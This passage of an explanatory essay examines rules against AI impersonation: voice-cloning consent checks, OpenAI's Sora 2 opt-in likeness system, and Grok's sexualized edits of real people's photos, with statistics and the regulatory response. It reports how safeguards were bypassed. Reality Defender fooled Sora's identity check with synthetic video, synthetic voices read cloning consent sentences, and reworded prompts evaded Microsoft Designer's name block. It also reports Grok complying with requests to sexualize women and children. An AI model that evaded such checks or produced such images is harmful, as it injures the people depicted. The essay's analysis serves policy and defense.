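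Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission figures in Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). That total covers every kind of impostor, including fake tax officials and fake companies. NBC Miami notes that little research exists on how often scammers use AI voices, so nobody knows how much of the loss is due to cloning.

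This fraud is the hardest case for a harm-based rule because the content itself is harmless. A sexual deepfake shows nudity, and dangerous instructions contain dangerous information, but a message in which a daughter asks her mother to lend her money for rent contains nothing a content filter would flag. The same words could belong to a radio play, or come from a real daughter who has lost her voice to illness and uses a clone to speak. The message is harmful when the caller is someone else and the mother doesn't know it, and neither fact appears in the script or the sound.

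The fake photograph of a candidate in a hospital bed presents a similar problem, but journalists can investigate a picture that spreads in public. The phone call reaches one frightened person, who may have to decide within minutes.

A company that blocked every script asking for money would mostly block legitimate messages. If 2,000 scripts asked for money and 20 of them were scams, the company would block 1,980 legitimate messages along with the 20 scams.

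Other scam scripts are easier to recognize, such as those in which a boss urgently needs gift card codes or a tax official threatens criminal charges. A harm-based rule can help with those, and ElevenLabs has automated systems that look for scams and can block some content before it is generated. The Consumer Federation of America tried several known scam scripts on Speechify, including a grandchild's plea for bail money, and Speechify read them all aloud without a warning. The federation's complaint is an advocacy document about one company and gives no success rates, but it suggests that Speechify was not catching even the easy cases.

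A list of famous voices is no better at protecting the grandchild, because the grandchild isn't on it. In early 2025, more than a year after ElevenLabs introduced its list, Consumer Reports cloned an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs and three other services only asked the user to tick a box or make a similar promise that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

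Putting everyone on the list would not solve the problem. People would have to give each cloning company a recording of their voice, and there would be too many false alarms. With a million listed voices and only one false match per million comparisons, the formula gives a 63% chance that an unlisted customer would match someone. Listed customers would match themselves. The company would therefore need another way to confirm that they were cloning their own voices, and if it could do that reliably, it would have little need for the list.

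### Asking the speaker to prove consent

An opt-in consent check replaces hundreds of comparisons with one, between the voice of the person at the microphone and the voice in the uploaded recording. The recorded person doesn't have to be famous, and nobody has to predict who the victim will be.

In practice, many consent checks have been weak. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined six companies and called on them to confirm consent by technical means. Four relied on the user's word. Resemble AI required live audio but accepted a recording played from a computer. Only Descript had a somewhat effective check, according to NBC Miami. It required a spoken consent statement, which was difficult to fake without another cloning service.

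By 2026, Speechify was asking users to read a script aloud as well as tick a box. But when the Consumer Federation of America tested the script check, Speechify accepted prerecorded audio that did not match the script. Such a check could mislead the public into thinking someone has verified consent.

To work, a consent check needs a sentence that the speaker could not have recorded earlier. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a language model writes a new sentence that states the speaker's consent and names the cloning model. The speaker reads it into a microphone, and speech recognition confirms the words. The system then clones the voice from that same recording, so it copies the voice that gave consent.

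If a user wants to clone a voice from older recordings, Saygili and colleagues' system must check that the user's voice matches them. It chooses a random sentence from about three million and gives the user 15 minutes to read it aloud. It then checks the words and compares the reader's voice with the uploaded recordings, using a threshold of 0.45. At that threshold, it wrongly rejects an estimated 0.5% of genuine speakers and accepts 0.45% of impostors.

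These rates come from only 13 people. With 84 pairs of recordings from the same speaker, a single rejection would have been 1.2%, so the 0.5% must be an estimate rather than a count. The error rate that would cause false alarms for 90% of customers when each is checked against a list of 500 voices is tolerable here, because the system makes only one comparison.

The main weakness is that a synthetic voice made with a less careful service can read the sentence, and testers have used this kind of workaround successfully. Saygili and colleagues' service refuses to generate any sentence currently in use as a test, but it cannot control what other services generate. In Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, Veed's co-founder called the workaround unrealistic, because someone who already has a clone has little reason to make another. That is a fair defense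 of Veed, but it doesn't help the victim, because a scammer can use the service with the weakest check. This is why Callum Hood, head of research at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Huo that a few vulnerable tools make all of them more vulnerable.

Companies also tend to leave out the check where cloning is easiest. Saygili and colleagues require it for "professional" clones, which need one to five minutes of speech. Their "instant" clones need as little as three seconds, and the user only has to state that the speaker agreed. ElevenLabs' check, Voice CAPTCHA, compares the uploaded voice with a live reading. In June 2024, Proof News found that it applied to the $99-a-month professional version but not to the $5 version its reporters tested. ElevenLabs' 2026 description of Voice CAPTCHA does not specify which clones require it. Quick clones matter most for fraud because a scammer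 may have only a few seconds of a private person's speech from a social media video.

Stricter checks would prevent some good uses. People who can no longer speak have perhaps the strongest reason to clone their own voice, but they can't read a new sentence aloud. Satirists are unlikely to get a politician's permission. A person would have to review some exceptions, which costs more and creates another opportunity for fraud.

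A speaker who consents to being cloned also hasn't consented to everything the clone will say. For example, an actor who agrees to narrate a children's book with a cloned voice has not agreed to endorse a candidate. Script rules are still useful because they can limit what a user does with a voice after the speaker has passed the check.

### Limiting access and tracing the caller

A company can also be selective about its customers. Respeecher, which serves the film and games industries, requires a signed agreement before it clones anyone's voice, according to Proof News. This should stop most casual abuse, but the process would be too slow and expensive for someone who wants to fix one word in a podcast.

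Asking for payment details is cheaper but a much weaker safeguard. ElevenLabs already required a credit card for cloning when someone used its software to make the Biden robocall. Payment details are more useful for identifying a customer after misuse than for preventing it. Speechify asked only for an email address when the Consumer Federation of America opened accounts, so investigators might have little information for tracing a customer.

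Tracing a recording starts with identifying which company's software made it. In the Biden case, ElevenLabs' detection tool gave only a 2% likelihood that the phone recording was synthetic or came from its software. After Pindrop removed background noise and silence, the tool gave an 84% match, according to Murphy and colleagues. Proof News got 98% for a sample it had generated with ElevenLabs, so the tool seems to work much better on clean audio than on a recorded call.

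In June 2026, ElevenLabs began embedding Google's inaudible watermark, SynthID, in its audio (Sood, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*, 2026). The watermark should be easier to detect than the traces a voice generator naturally leaves, provided it survives transmission over a phone line. It identifies the audio as artificial but doesn't show whether the speaker consented.

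Platforms can instead search for imitations of particular people. In September 2026, YouTube added voice matching to its likeness detection for creators (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). A person is harder to recognize in a clone than in a real recording. When Kato held false matches between real recordings to about 1%, the software recognized the imitated actor in only 6% to 57% of clones, depending on the program and the cloning tool.

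None of these methods is likely to help the grandparent in time. The Biden robocall went to many voters, and the state attorney general's office had a recording that experts could analyze. A scam call usually reaches one person, who probably doesn't record it and may not learn that the voice was fake until the money is gone.

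## Sora 2: nobody without consent, with exceptions

A video generator can copy a person's face, voice and movements at once. OpenAI released its second video generator, Sora 2, on September 30, 2025, with an invite-only app for making and sharing ten-second clips. Six months earlier, it had begun letting ChatGPT make pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. Sora 2 reversed that default for living people. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not request public figures in a text prompt, and the app blocked videos of any other real person who had not opted in. OpenAI also barred video uploads and restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people.

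### What a person could allow and take back

OpenAI first called its consent feature *cameos* and later *characters*. New users recorded themselves speaking and from several angles, and could then decide whether others could make videos of them, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). The recording gave the model a face and voice to copy. It also served as proof of consent, because the app asked users to do specific things, such as turn their head or say certain numbers, to confirm that a live person was at the camera.

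According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could revoke access to their cameo at any time. They could also see, delete or report any video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, by contrast, found ChatGPT's false story about him by chance.

Revoking access could not remove copies that people had already posted elsewhere. OpenAI put a moving watermark on downloaded videos, but apps for removing it went on sale within days, as Combs reported in *OpenAI promises stronger protection on Sora 2 after Bryan Cranston complains*.

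At launch, users could also set preferences for how their likeness behaved, and OpenAI gave the example of always wearing a fedora. OpenAI added more serious controls in October, after criticism of abusive deepfakes. Users could now keep their likeness out of political content or ban certain words, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora*. They wrote these limits as plain text instructions, such as "don't let me say this word", an example quoted by Creative Bloq.

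Such instructions let people agree to some videos of themselves and not others, which is closer to real consent than a single yes or no. A few celebrities agreed to a wide range of videos. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, users made videos of the boxer and influencer Jake Paul causing a scene on an airplane and facing police over an invented hit-and-run, and Paul reportedly shared one himself. A ban on all public figures, like DALL·E 3's, would have blocked those videos too.

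### The harm checks

Harm rules still applied to videos of people who had opted in. Classifiers scanned prompts, video frames and audio transcripts, and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's policies examined finished videos. When a video featured a real person, further classifiers checked for nudity or racy content, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

OpenAI tested these checks with thousands of red-teaming prompts. It ran them through a version of the model built to comply with every request, then measured how many violating videos the checks blocked and how many acceptable ones they let through.

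| Category | Violating videos blocked | Acceptable videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |

Sora 2's safeguards scored better on both measures for sexual content with a real person's likeness than for other sexual content. A stricter threshold alone could not explain this, because it would also have blocked more acceptable videos. Either the classifiers were better at these cases or the test prompts were easier.

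Even these rates could produce many mistaken blocks. If 100 of 10,000 videos with a real person's likeness broke the rules on sexual content, the checks would block about 98 of them, along with about 238 of the 9,900 acceptable videos. Roughly seven in ten blocks would be mistakes. The true share of mistaken blocks was probably lower, because red-teaming prompts are harder to judge than ordinary requests.

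The table has no row for the consent rule. OpenAI did not report how often the app blocked videos of people who had not opted in, or how often it blocked videos of invented people by mistake. It also gave no results for harassment, defamation or fraud, and noted that some misuse depends too much on context for the model's own safeguards to judge. Most of the problems after launch were of these kinds.

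### Why OpenAI treated video differently

OpenAI said it had set stricter policies for Sora than for image generation because of Sora's "greater realism and the addition of motion and audio". Realism is a good reason to forbid convincing fakes but a weaker reason to forbid every depiction of a public figure, since motion doesn't make an obvious cartoon of a senator any more deceptive.

The argument from audio is stronger. OpenAI checked speech by scanning a transcript, which contains the words but not the voice. If a video appeared to show a candidate announcing that she had quit the race, the transcript would look the same as if an invented character had spoken. The same difficulty arises when a grandchild's cloned voice pleads for money. A rule about who appears in the video avoids it.

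### The dead were exempt

The system card described a block on "real people" without mentioning an exception for the dead. But OpenAI told PCMag, as quoted by Futurism, that it would "allow the generation of historical figures", so the exemption was deliberate. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and Kurt Cobain, and of Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair.

Relatives objected within days. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. Kelly Carlin-McCall, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, received daily emails about videos of him and called fighting them overwhelming, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). OpenAI replied that there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures. It let the estates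 of "recently deceased" public figures request a block, but did not define the term.

Martin Luther King Jr. had been dead for 57 years, so that offer might not have covered him. Fake videos showed him stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused all videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. The joint statement, quoted in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025), gave public figures and their families the final say over the use of their likeness. Estates could now ask OpenAI to block a person, with no mention of how recently the person had died.

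Here the rule was wrong, at least by OpenAI's own later standard. The app allowed King because OpenAI had chosen to allow historical figures. Better harm checks might have caught the most openly racist videos. But a man stealing groceries is a common scene in comedy, and the video was demeaning because it put King in a racist stereotype. Few harm classifiers could reliably judge how the choice of person changes a scene's meaning.

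The pause stopped the abuse but also blocked legitimate uses, such as a respectful reconstruction for a history class. It left the default for other dead people unchanged. PC Gamer criticized OpenAI for leaving it to families to request a block after the damage had begun. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would distinguish public figures from historical ones, or whether families would have to apply individually.

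### Bryan Cranston appeared without opting in

Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*, was alive and had not opted in, but users generated his face and voice. He reported this to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, the union, OpenAI, Cranston and three organizations representing talent agents issued a joint statement, reposted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations," said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in, and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

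This was a failure of enforcement. The statement said that OpenAI had required opt-in consent from the start, and the system card published on launch day confirms it. Some news reports described the original policy as an opt-out, possibly because OpenAI did at first require the owners of copyrighted characters to opt out. OpenAI reversed that rule after about a week, by which time users had made videos such as one of a Nazi SpongeBob SquarePants, according to Creative Bloq.

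Those two defaults may have conflicted. Cranston's character Walter White has Cranston's face, so a request for the character could have produced the actor's likeness without using his name. OpenAI has not explained what happened, so this is a guess, but DALL·E 3 also drew public figures whom the prompt didn't name.

One famous case does not show how often the block failed, because even a rare failure can cause a scandal on a popular app. In the Tow Center's test that month, Sora depicted only people who had made their likeness available, so the block probably handled most simple requests.

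The union had some bargaining power that other victims lack. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* described pressure from several Hollywood organizations at once. A private person whose face appeared by mistake would have had to rely on the app's reporting button.

### Passing as someone else

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, attacked the consent check. Within 24 hours of the launch, its staff used synthetic video and audio of chief executives and entertainers to register cameos in those people's names. Colman, the company's chief executive, reports in *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours* that every attempt succeeded.

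OpenAI did not dispute the result. Ostrovsky (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* that a spokesperson called the deepfake system "sophisticated" and said the company was continually making Sora more resistant to such misuse. Colman replied that "any smart 10th grader" could find the tools. He also reported that Reality Defender's own software flagged all the fakes with more than 95% confidence. But he gave no false alarm rate, and a detector that rejected many genuine users could achieve the same result.

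This too was a failure of enforcement, but the rule made it possible by allowing depictions of people who consent. A company with such a rule has to verify that the person consenting is the person shown, a check that can be fooled and that a ban on all real people wouldn't need. Voice-cloning services face the same problem when someone uses a synthetic voice to read their test sentence.

A successful impostor would also gain the controls meant for the victim, deciding who could use the likeness and seeing the drafts, and the victim might never find out. Colman's description implies that Sora also compared new faces with a database of protected people. Such a blocklist could further protect an executive or entertainer, although it failed in this test. It would probably not include a classmate.

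### Consent to more than anyone expected

Even genuine consent did not rule out misuse. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone on Sora use her cameo, and found that a stranger had made a video showing her as pregnant. The stranger's profile consisted entirely of videos of pregnant women, and Notopoulos recognized it as fetish content. In *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, Willison (2025) doubted that any classifier could protect people from this, because there are so many fetishes.

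Both kinds of check had worked as designed. Notopoulos had given permission, and a video of a clothed pregnant woman breaks no rule on sexual content. The evidence of sexual intent was in the stranger's other videos, which a check on one prompt and one clip would not cover. The text instructions that OpenAI introduced in October could have helped only if Notopoulos had thought of this use in advance.

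By March 2026, OpenAI offered a better solution. It said people could turn on a stricter setting that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. A limit on changing someone's body would cover the pregnancy video without having to identify it as a fetish, and could also cover a video that made a classmate look heavier. But it would block many harmless jokes, such as a friend turned into a giant, so it makes sense to let each person decide whether to turn it on.

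### Photos of friends, and the end of the app

On March 23, 2026, OpenAI described another change, which let users upload photos of family and friends and turn them into videos after attesting that the people shown had consented. The app no longer required a recording from each person, so the rule now depended on the uploader's word, much like the tick boxes on voice-cloning sites.

OpenAI compensated with stricter harm rules for videos made from such photos than for videos of characters, and the rules were stricter still for photos of children or people who looked young. This is a reasonable use of a combined rule, because a company that is less certain of consent can allow less content. But OpenAI published no test results for the new limits. People could also see and delete videos of their character, but OpenAI described no way for people in uploaded photos to do the same. If someone uploaded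 a photo of a classmate and lied about consent, the classmate would have to rely on the harm checks.

Outsiders had little time to test the change, because OpenAI announced the end of Sora the next day. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the service was using a lot of computing power during a shortage. The app and website closed on April 26. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the scheduled closing date for the API, which developers used to access the model. Because the stated reasons concerned resources rather than safety, the closure is not evidence that opt-in consent had failed.

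In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a possible revival of Sora. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, OpenAI was in talks with an unnamed startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. Its founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former head Bill Peebles and the investor Sujay Jaswa. The startup would adapt the model and sell software or services based on it, and OpenAI would receive a stake. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights, and neither had commented publicly.

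A new owner of the model would not necessarily get the consent system with it. Cameos were a feature of the app, and most of the checks OpenAI described ran on prompts and finished videos rather than inside the video model. The new owner would have to rebuild them or design its own.

### How Google's Veo differs

Google's video model Veo starts from a narrower rule, the "Celebrity" category on Google Cloud, which blocks well-known people unless Google has exempted the project. The main difference is that Sora let the person in the video grant access and later revoke it, while Google grants its exemption to the customer who makes the videos. That suits a film studio with signed contracts, but the actor has no direct control over the setting. The artist's agreement also didn't help the developer who complained on Google's forum.

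Sora's rule also covered more people. It was supposed to give an unknown person who had never opened the app the same protection as a film star. Veo's celebrity category doesn't cover that person, so only Google's other rules could protect them. But Veo doesn't need to verify the identity of everyone who wants to appear in a video, so it has no equivalent of the check that Reality Defender fooled.

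### The case for control

The problems with Sora support some of the arguments for giving people control over their likeness. The person in a video often understands a harm that no classifier has a category for, as Notopoulos did. Opt-in consent also spares people from endlessly searching for uses of their likeness. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, said it was not feasible for rights holders to find every use of their material, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025).

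Performers could also lose income, because they earn a living from a face and voice that a free app can imitate. United Talent Agency, which represents actors, called unlicensed use "exploitation, not innovation". The actress Chaley Rose told NPR that she would hate for her image to appear without her permission or control over the performance.

The law gives people some of this control, but how much depends on the state. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article about Sora, reports that most American states, but not all, recognize a *right of publicity*, which lets people act against the misappropriation of their likeness. In California, heirs hold the right for 70 years after a public figure's death. Bernice King pointed out that some states allow up to 100 years.

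Newer laws deal directly with digital copies:

- California enacted two laws on digital replicas in September 2024, AB 2602 and AB 1836, which SAG-AFTRA hosted the governor to sign. The first concerns living performers' contracts, and the second concerns performers who have died.
- The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, bans publishing intimate images of children or of adults who have not consented. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a request, a duty enforceable from May 2026.
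- The proposed NO FAKES Act would set a national standard against unauthorized digital replicas of anyone's voice or likeness. It was still pending in October 2025, when OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and Cranston endorsed it together.

The Take It Down Act works like a combined rule because it requires a real person, a particular kind of harm and a lack of consent. The NO FAKES Act is closer to an entity-based rule with opt-in consent. Both rely on people to act after a copy exists. Adam Streisand, a lawyer for celebrity estates, doubted that courts run by humans could keep up with the volume, in remarks to NBC News that Futurism quoted. That is a reason to have the generator block copies as well.

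### A veto over commentary

The main objection is that giving people control over their likeness also gives them control over what others may express about them. Sora's political setting is the clearest example, because a politician could opt in and then forbid political commentary, which would leave users free to make flattering videos but not critical ones. If a politician never opted in, users could not make realistic satire of them at all. OpenAI had rejected this result for still images six months earlier.

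American courts are wary of such vetoes when the government imposes them. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* explains that courts usually apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to restrictions based on the content of speech, with exceptions for categories such as obscenity, defamation and fraud. Those exceptions are defined by kinds of harm rather than lists of people. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law on election deepfakes after Elon Musk's company X challenged it on free speech grounds. Jameson Spivack of the Future of Privacy Forum told Ostrovsky that laws therefore tend to require labels rather than ban AI content.

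These limits apply to governments, so OpenAI is free to refuse any video request. But its opt-out for estates went further than some of the rights it resembled. Bernice King described inherited likeness rights as protection against unauthorized commercial use, while OpenAI's opt-out could also block noncommercial videos, such as a free documentary.

The objection gets stronger the longer a person has been dead. If heirs had control for 70 years after a death, King's heirs could decide who may depict him until 2038, and with 100 years, until 2068. By then most viewers would know him only from history, and historians may want to show things that an estate dislikes. Heirs can also disagree with each other, or with what the dead person would have wanted.

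Bernice King answered that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were foolishness. She added that her father had not been an elected official. Her first point fits the grocery store video well, but someone would have to decide which videos are foolish, and a family is not a neutral judge. Her second point is more useful as a rule. A company could give politicians less control than performers or private people, because voters have a stronger interest in mocking those who govern them. OpenAI would then have to decide who counts as a politician, and would still need to stop a realistic video in which a candidate appears to quit the race.

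The complaint that such rules favor the famous applies mainly to OpenAI's treatment of the dead. Its opt-in rule gave all living people the same protection on paper, famous or not. After death, protection depended on a representative who knew about the problem and could make a request. King's estate secured a pause within about two weeks of launch. A family with no lawyer, whose relative became briefly famous for dying in an accident, might not know it could ask.

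## Grok and sexual images of real people

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case for a combined rule, because the harm requires both a real person and sexual content. A photo of a classmate is harmless, and many services allow sexual pictures of invented adults. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image editor to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok usually refused to produce nudity but edited images to show real people in bikinis and underwear on request, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

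### Millions of images in eleven days

Making and sharing a sexual fake used to take four steps: finding a capable tool, obtaining a photo of the victim, generating the picture in private and distributing it elsewhere (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). On X, a user could do all of this by replying to someone's photo with a request, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in late December. Of the mentions that were replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster.

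Requests surged after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. The *New York Times* reporters used two AI models to analyze 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

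The Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose count included men and children, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days. In a random sample of 20,000 images, it found that 65% were sexualized, including 101 images of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the center scaled these results up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, which gave about 23,000 sexualized images of children. Sampling error alone would put that figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

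The center's definition of a sexualized picture matters more than the sampling error, because it included any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. The Journal noted that the center's report did not give the number of people who had consented. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualized pictures, and the number of nonconsensual ones is unknown.

### What X prohibited, and what regulators did

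X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on January 8 or 9 (reports differ). On January 14 it announced that nobody could use the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It blocked users worldwide from editing existing images in this way, but blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal.

This combined rule had no exception for consent. The picture that started the surge, which showed Musk in a bikini, would have broken it even though he presumably consented.

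The rule had gaps in its wording and in where it applied. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule did not cover Grok's separate app and website, which were still producing photorealistic nude images of real people on January 15, according to a timeline by Futurism.

Governments reacted quickly. A European Commission spokesman called the output illegal and "appalling", and the Paris prosecutor widened an existing investigation of X (Fortune, 2026). The British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation (Holyrood), as did California. Indonesia and Malaysia imposed bans, though Indonesia later lifted its ban. In June, Canada's privacy watchdog found that Grok had violated privacy law (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*).

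The European Commission also began a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

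In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). xAI has blamed users. In July, it sued a man for allegedly making child sexual abuse material and described Grok in its complaint as a "neutral tool, subject to user control" (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*).

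### Checks after the promised fixes

After X announced its new limits, nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of prompts through Grok and found that it still produced sexualized images, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Another check found that Grok still undressed men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

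The largest later study is by Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. They sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between February 19 and March 27, after both of X's restrictions, and could analyze 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of those (3.05%), a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied.

The January figure of 65% covers every picture of someone in revealing clothing, while the March figure of 3% covers only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues, who produced the March figure, had no earlier data of their own for comparison, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how well X's restrictions worked.

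They also found that 839 users were responsible for the 1,526 cases, and that nine of those users accounted for a fifth. If X had suspended each user after the first confirmed case, and none had returned with a new account, 687 cases (45%) would not have happened. Better enforcement against repeat offenders could have prevented much of this abuse without a better image classifier.

In June 2026, WIRED looked through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of pages with explicit images and videos, including deepfakes of famous women. Grok does not automatically publish its output there, so users had probably made many more. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the prompts WIRED tried, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Google's Gemini rejected one prompt but also drew a celebrity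 trapped in a giant's hand. Like the pregnancy video on Sora, such a picture may be sexual to the person who requests it but contain nothing a nudity filter would catch.

The restrictions had some effect. Antipov (2026) reports in *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine* that researchers told WIRED it had become harder to undress real people with Grok, and that users of specialized forums complained about stricter moderation.

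### Why a list of celebrities misses most victims

Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A Google model identified public figures in only 6% of the images. It would have missed some minor celebrities, but Bouchaud concluded that most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or niche influencers.

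Some of the people in the images were children. In several cases, teenagers posted photos of themselves with an innocent request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users then asked Grok to sexualize the photos. The lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee describes abusers who used one girl's yearbook and homecoming pictures. No company could have put these girls on a list of public figures in advance.

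Fontana and colleagues used a model to sort the people targeted in their 1,526 cases by public role. Celebrities and politicians together made up about 29%, content creators 25%, and private individuals 23%. About 81% of targets appeared feminine. The categories are unreliable because the model's labels matched human labels only 52% of the time, and the researchers think they undercounted private individuals. The share of famous people was higher than in Bouchaud's sample, possibly because the categories differed or because the tool's users changed after X restricted it to subscribers.

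Even among famous people, users targeted many different individuals. The two named most often each appeared in 28 conversations, less than 2% of the total, so blocking a short list of the most likely victims' names would have prevented very little.

The pattern extends beyond Grok. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request sexual fakes. It identified 24,105 images and videos from early 2026, of which 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had put that share at 4.7%, but one of the main sites they examined allowed only celebrity targets, so part of the increase comes from looking at a different community. The 2026 study counted any influencer with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, so a list of names to refuse that covered every celebrity, including those influencers, would still have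 missed more than half of the material.

Lists can also fail to protect the people on them. In January 2024, pornographic AI images of Taylor Swift spread widely on X. 404 Media traced some of them to a group whose members used Microsoft's Designer, an image tool that blocked Swift's name but failed to match reworded requests to her. X then temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name, which also made it harder to find harmless posts about her.

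### What a nudity filter lets through

A nudity filter works equally well for famous and unknown people, but Grok's output shows how much abuse can involve too little nudity to trigger it. Fontana and colleagues classified the edits that users had requested, and one conversation could include several kinds.

| Requested edit | Share of the 1,526 cases |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothes or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
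| A sexualized outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothes or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
| A specific costume | 28.4% |
| Added effects, props or people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or viewing angle | 20.2% |
| A different or more transparent material | 14.7% |
| Enlarged body parts | 10.3% |

In nearly 58% of the cases, users had not asked Grok to remove clothes or increase nudity. Some of those requests may still have produced nude pictures, which a filter on the finished image would have caught. But the filter would not have caught a woman in a bunny costume or a suggestive pose, because similar pictures of models are common in advertising. High recall on sexual content, such as OpenAI has reported, does not help if the policy behind the test does not count these pictures as violations.

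The same clothing can also be far more degrading in one picture than in another. Indicator reported that Grok put a bikini on the body of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to put a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor. A filter that measured exposed skin would treat the picture of Good much like an ordinary photo of someone in a bikini.

### What a combined rule has to decide

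A combined rule has to determine whether the person is real, whether they have consented, and whether the requested change would harm them.

A system can recognize that someone is probably real without identifying them. An uploaded photo is strong evidence, and the most common requests to Grok were to change an existing picture. Some uploads show invented people, and the researchers' annotators occasionally disagreed about whether a person was real. A company could treat everyone in a realistic photo as real. This would block some sexual edits of fictional characters, but it would protect private people, such as classmates, without a list of names.

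Requests without a photo are harder to filter, because a description can produce a real person's face, as happened with DALL·E 3. A service that refuses all sexual images avoids the problem. xAI permits some sexual content, so Grok's filters have to distinguish invented adults from real ones, which may require face matching.

Consent is harder to establish, but a service that assumed it was absent would rarely be wrong. Users presented themselves as the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 cases. If those 57 were telling the truth and nobody else had permission, a service that refused every request would have turned away a consenting person in less than 4% of cases. X could check whether the person asking had posted the photo, but that would prove little, since anyone can download a classmate's picture and post it again. Someone who wants such an edit could instead pass a live identity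 check like Sora's, which would be better evidence. The service should refuse all such edits of children, whatever anyone says about consent.

To judge the harm, it helps to compare the finished picture with the original. Let s(x) be the sexual content score of the original photo and s(y) the score of the edited one. A rule based on the level refuses when s(y) ≥ t. A rule based on the change refuses when

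s(y) − s(x) ≥ d

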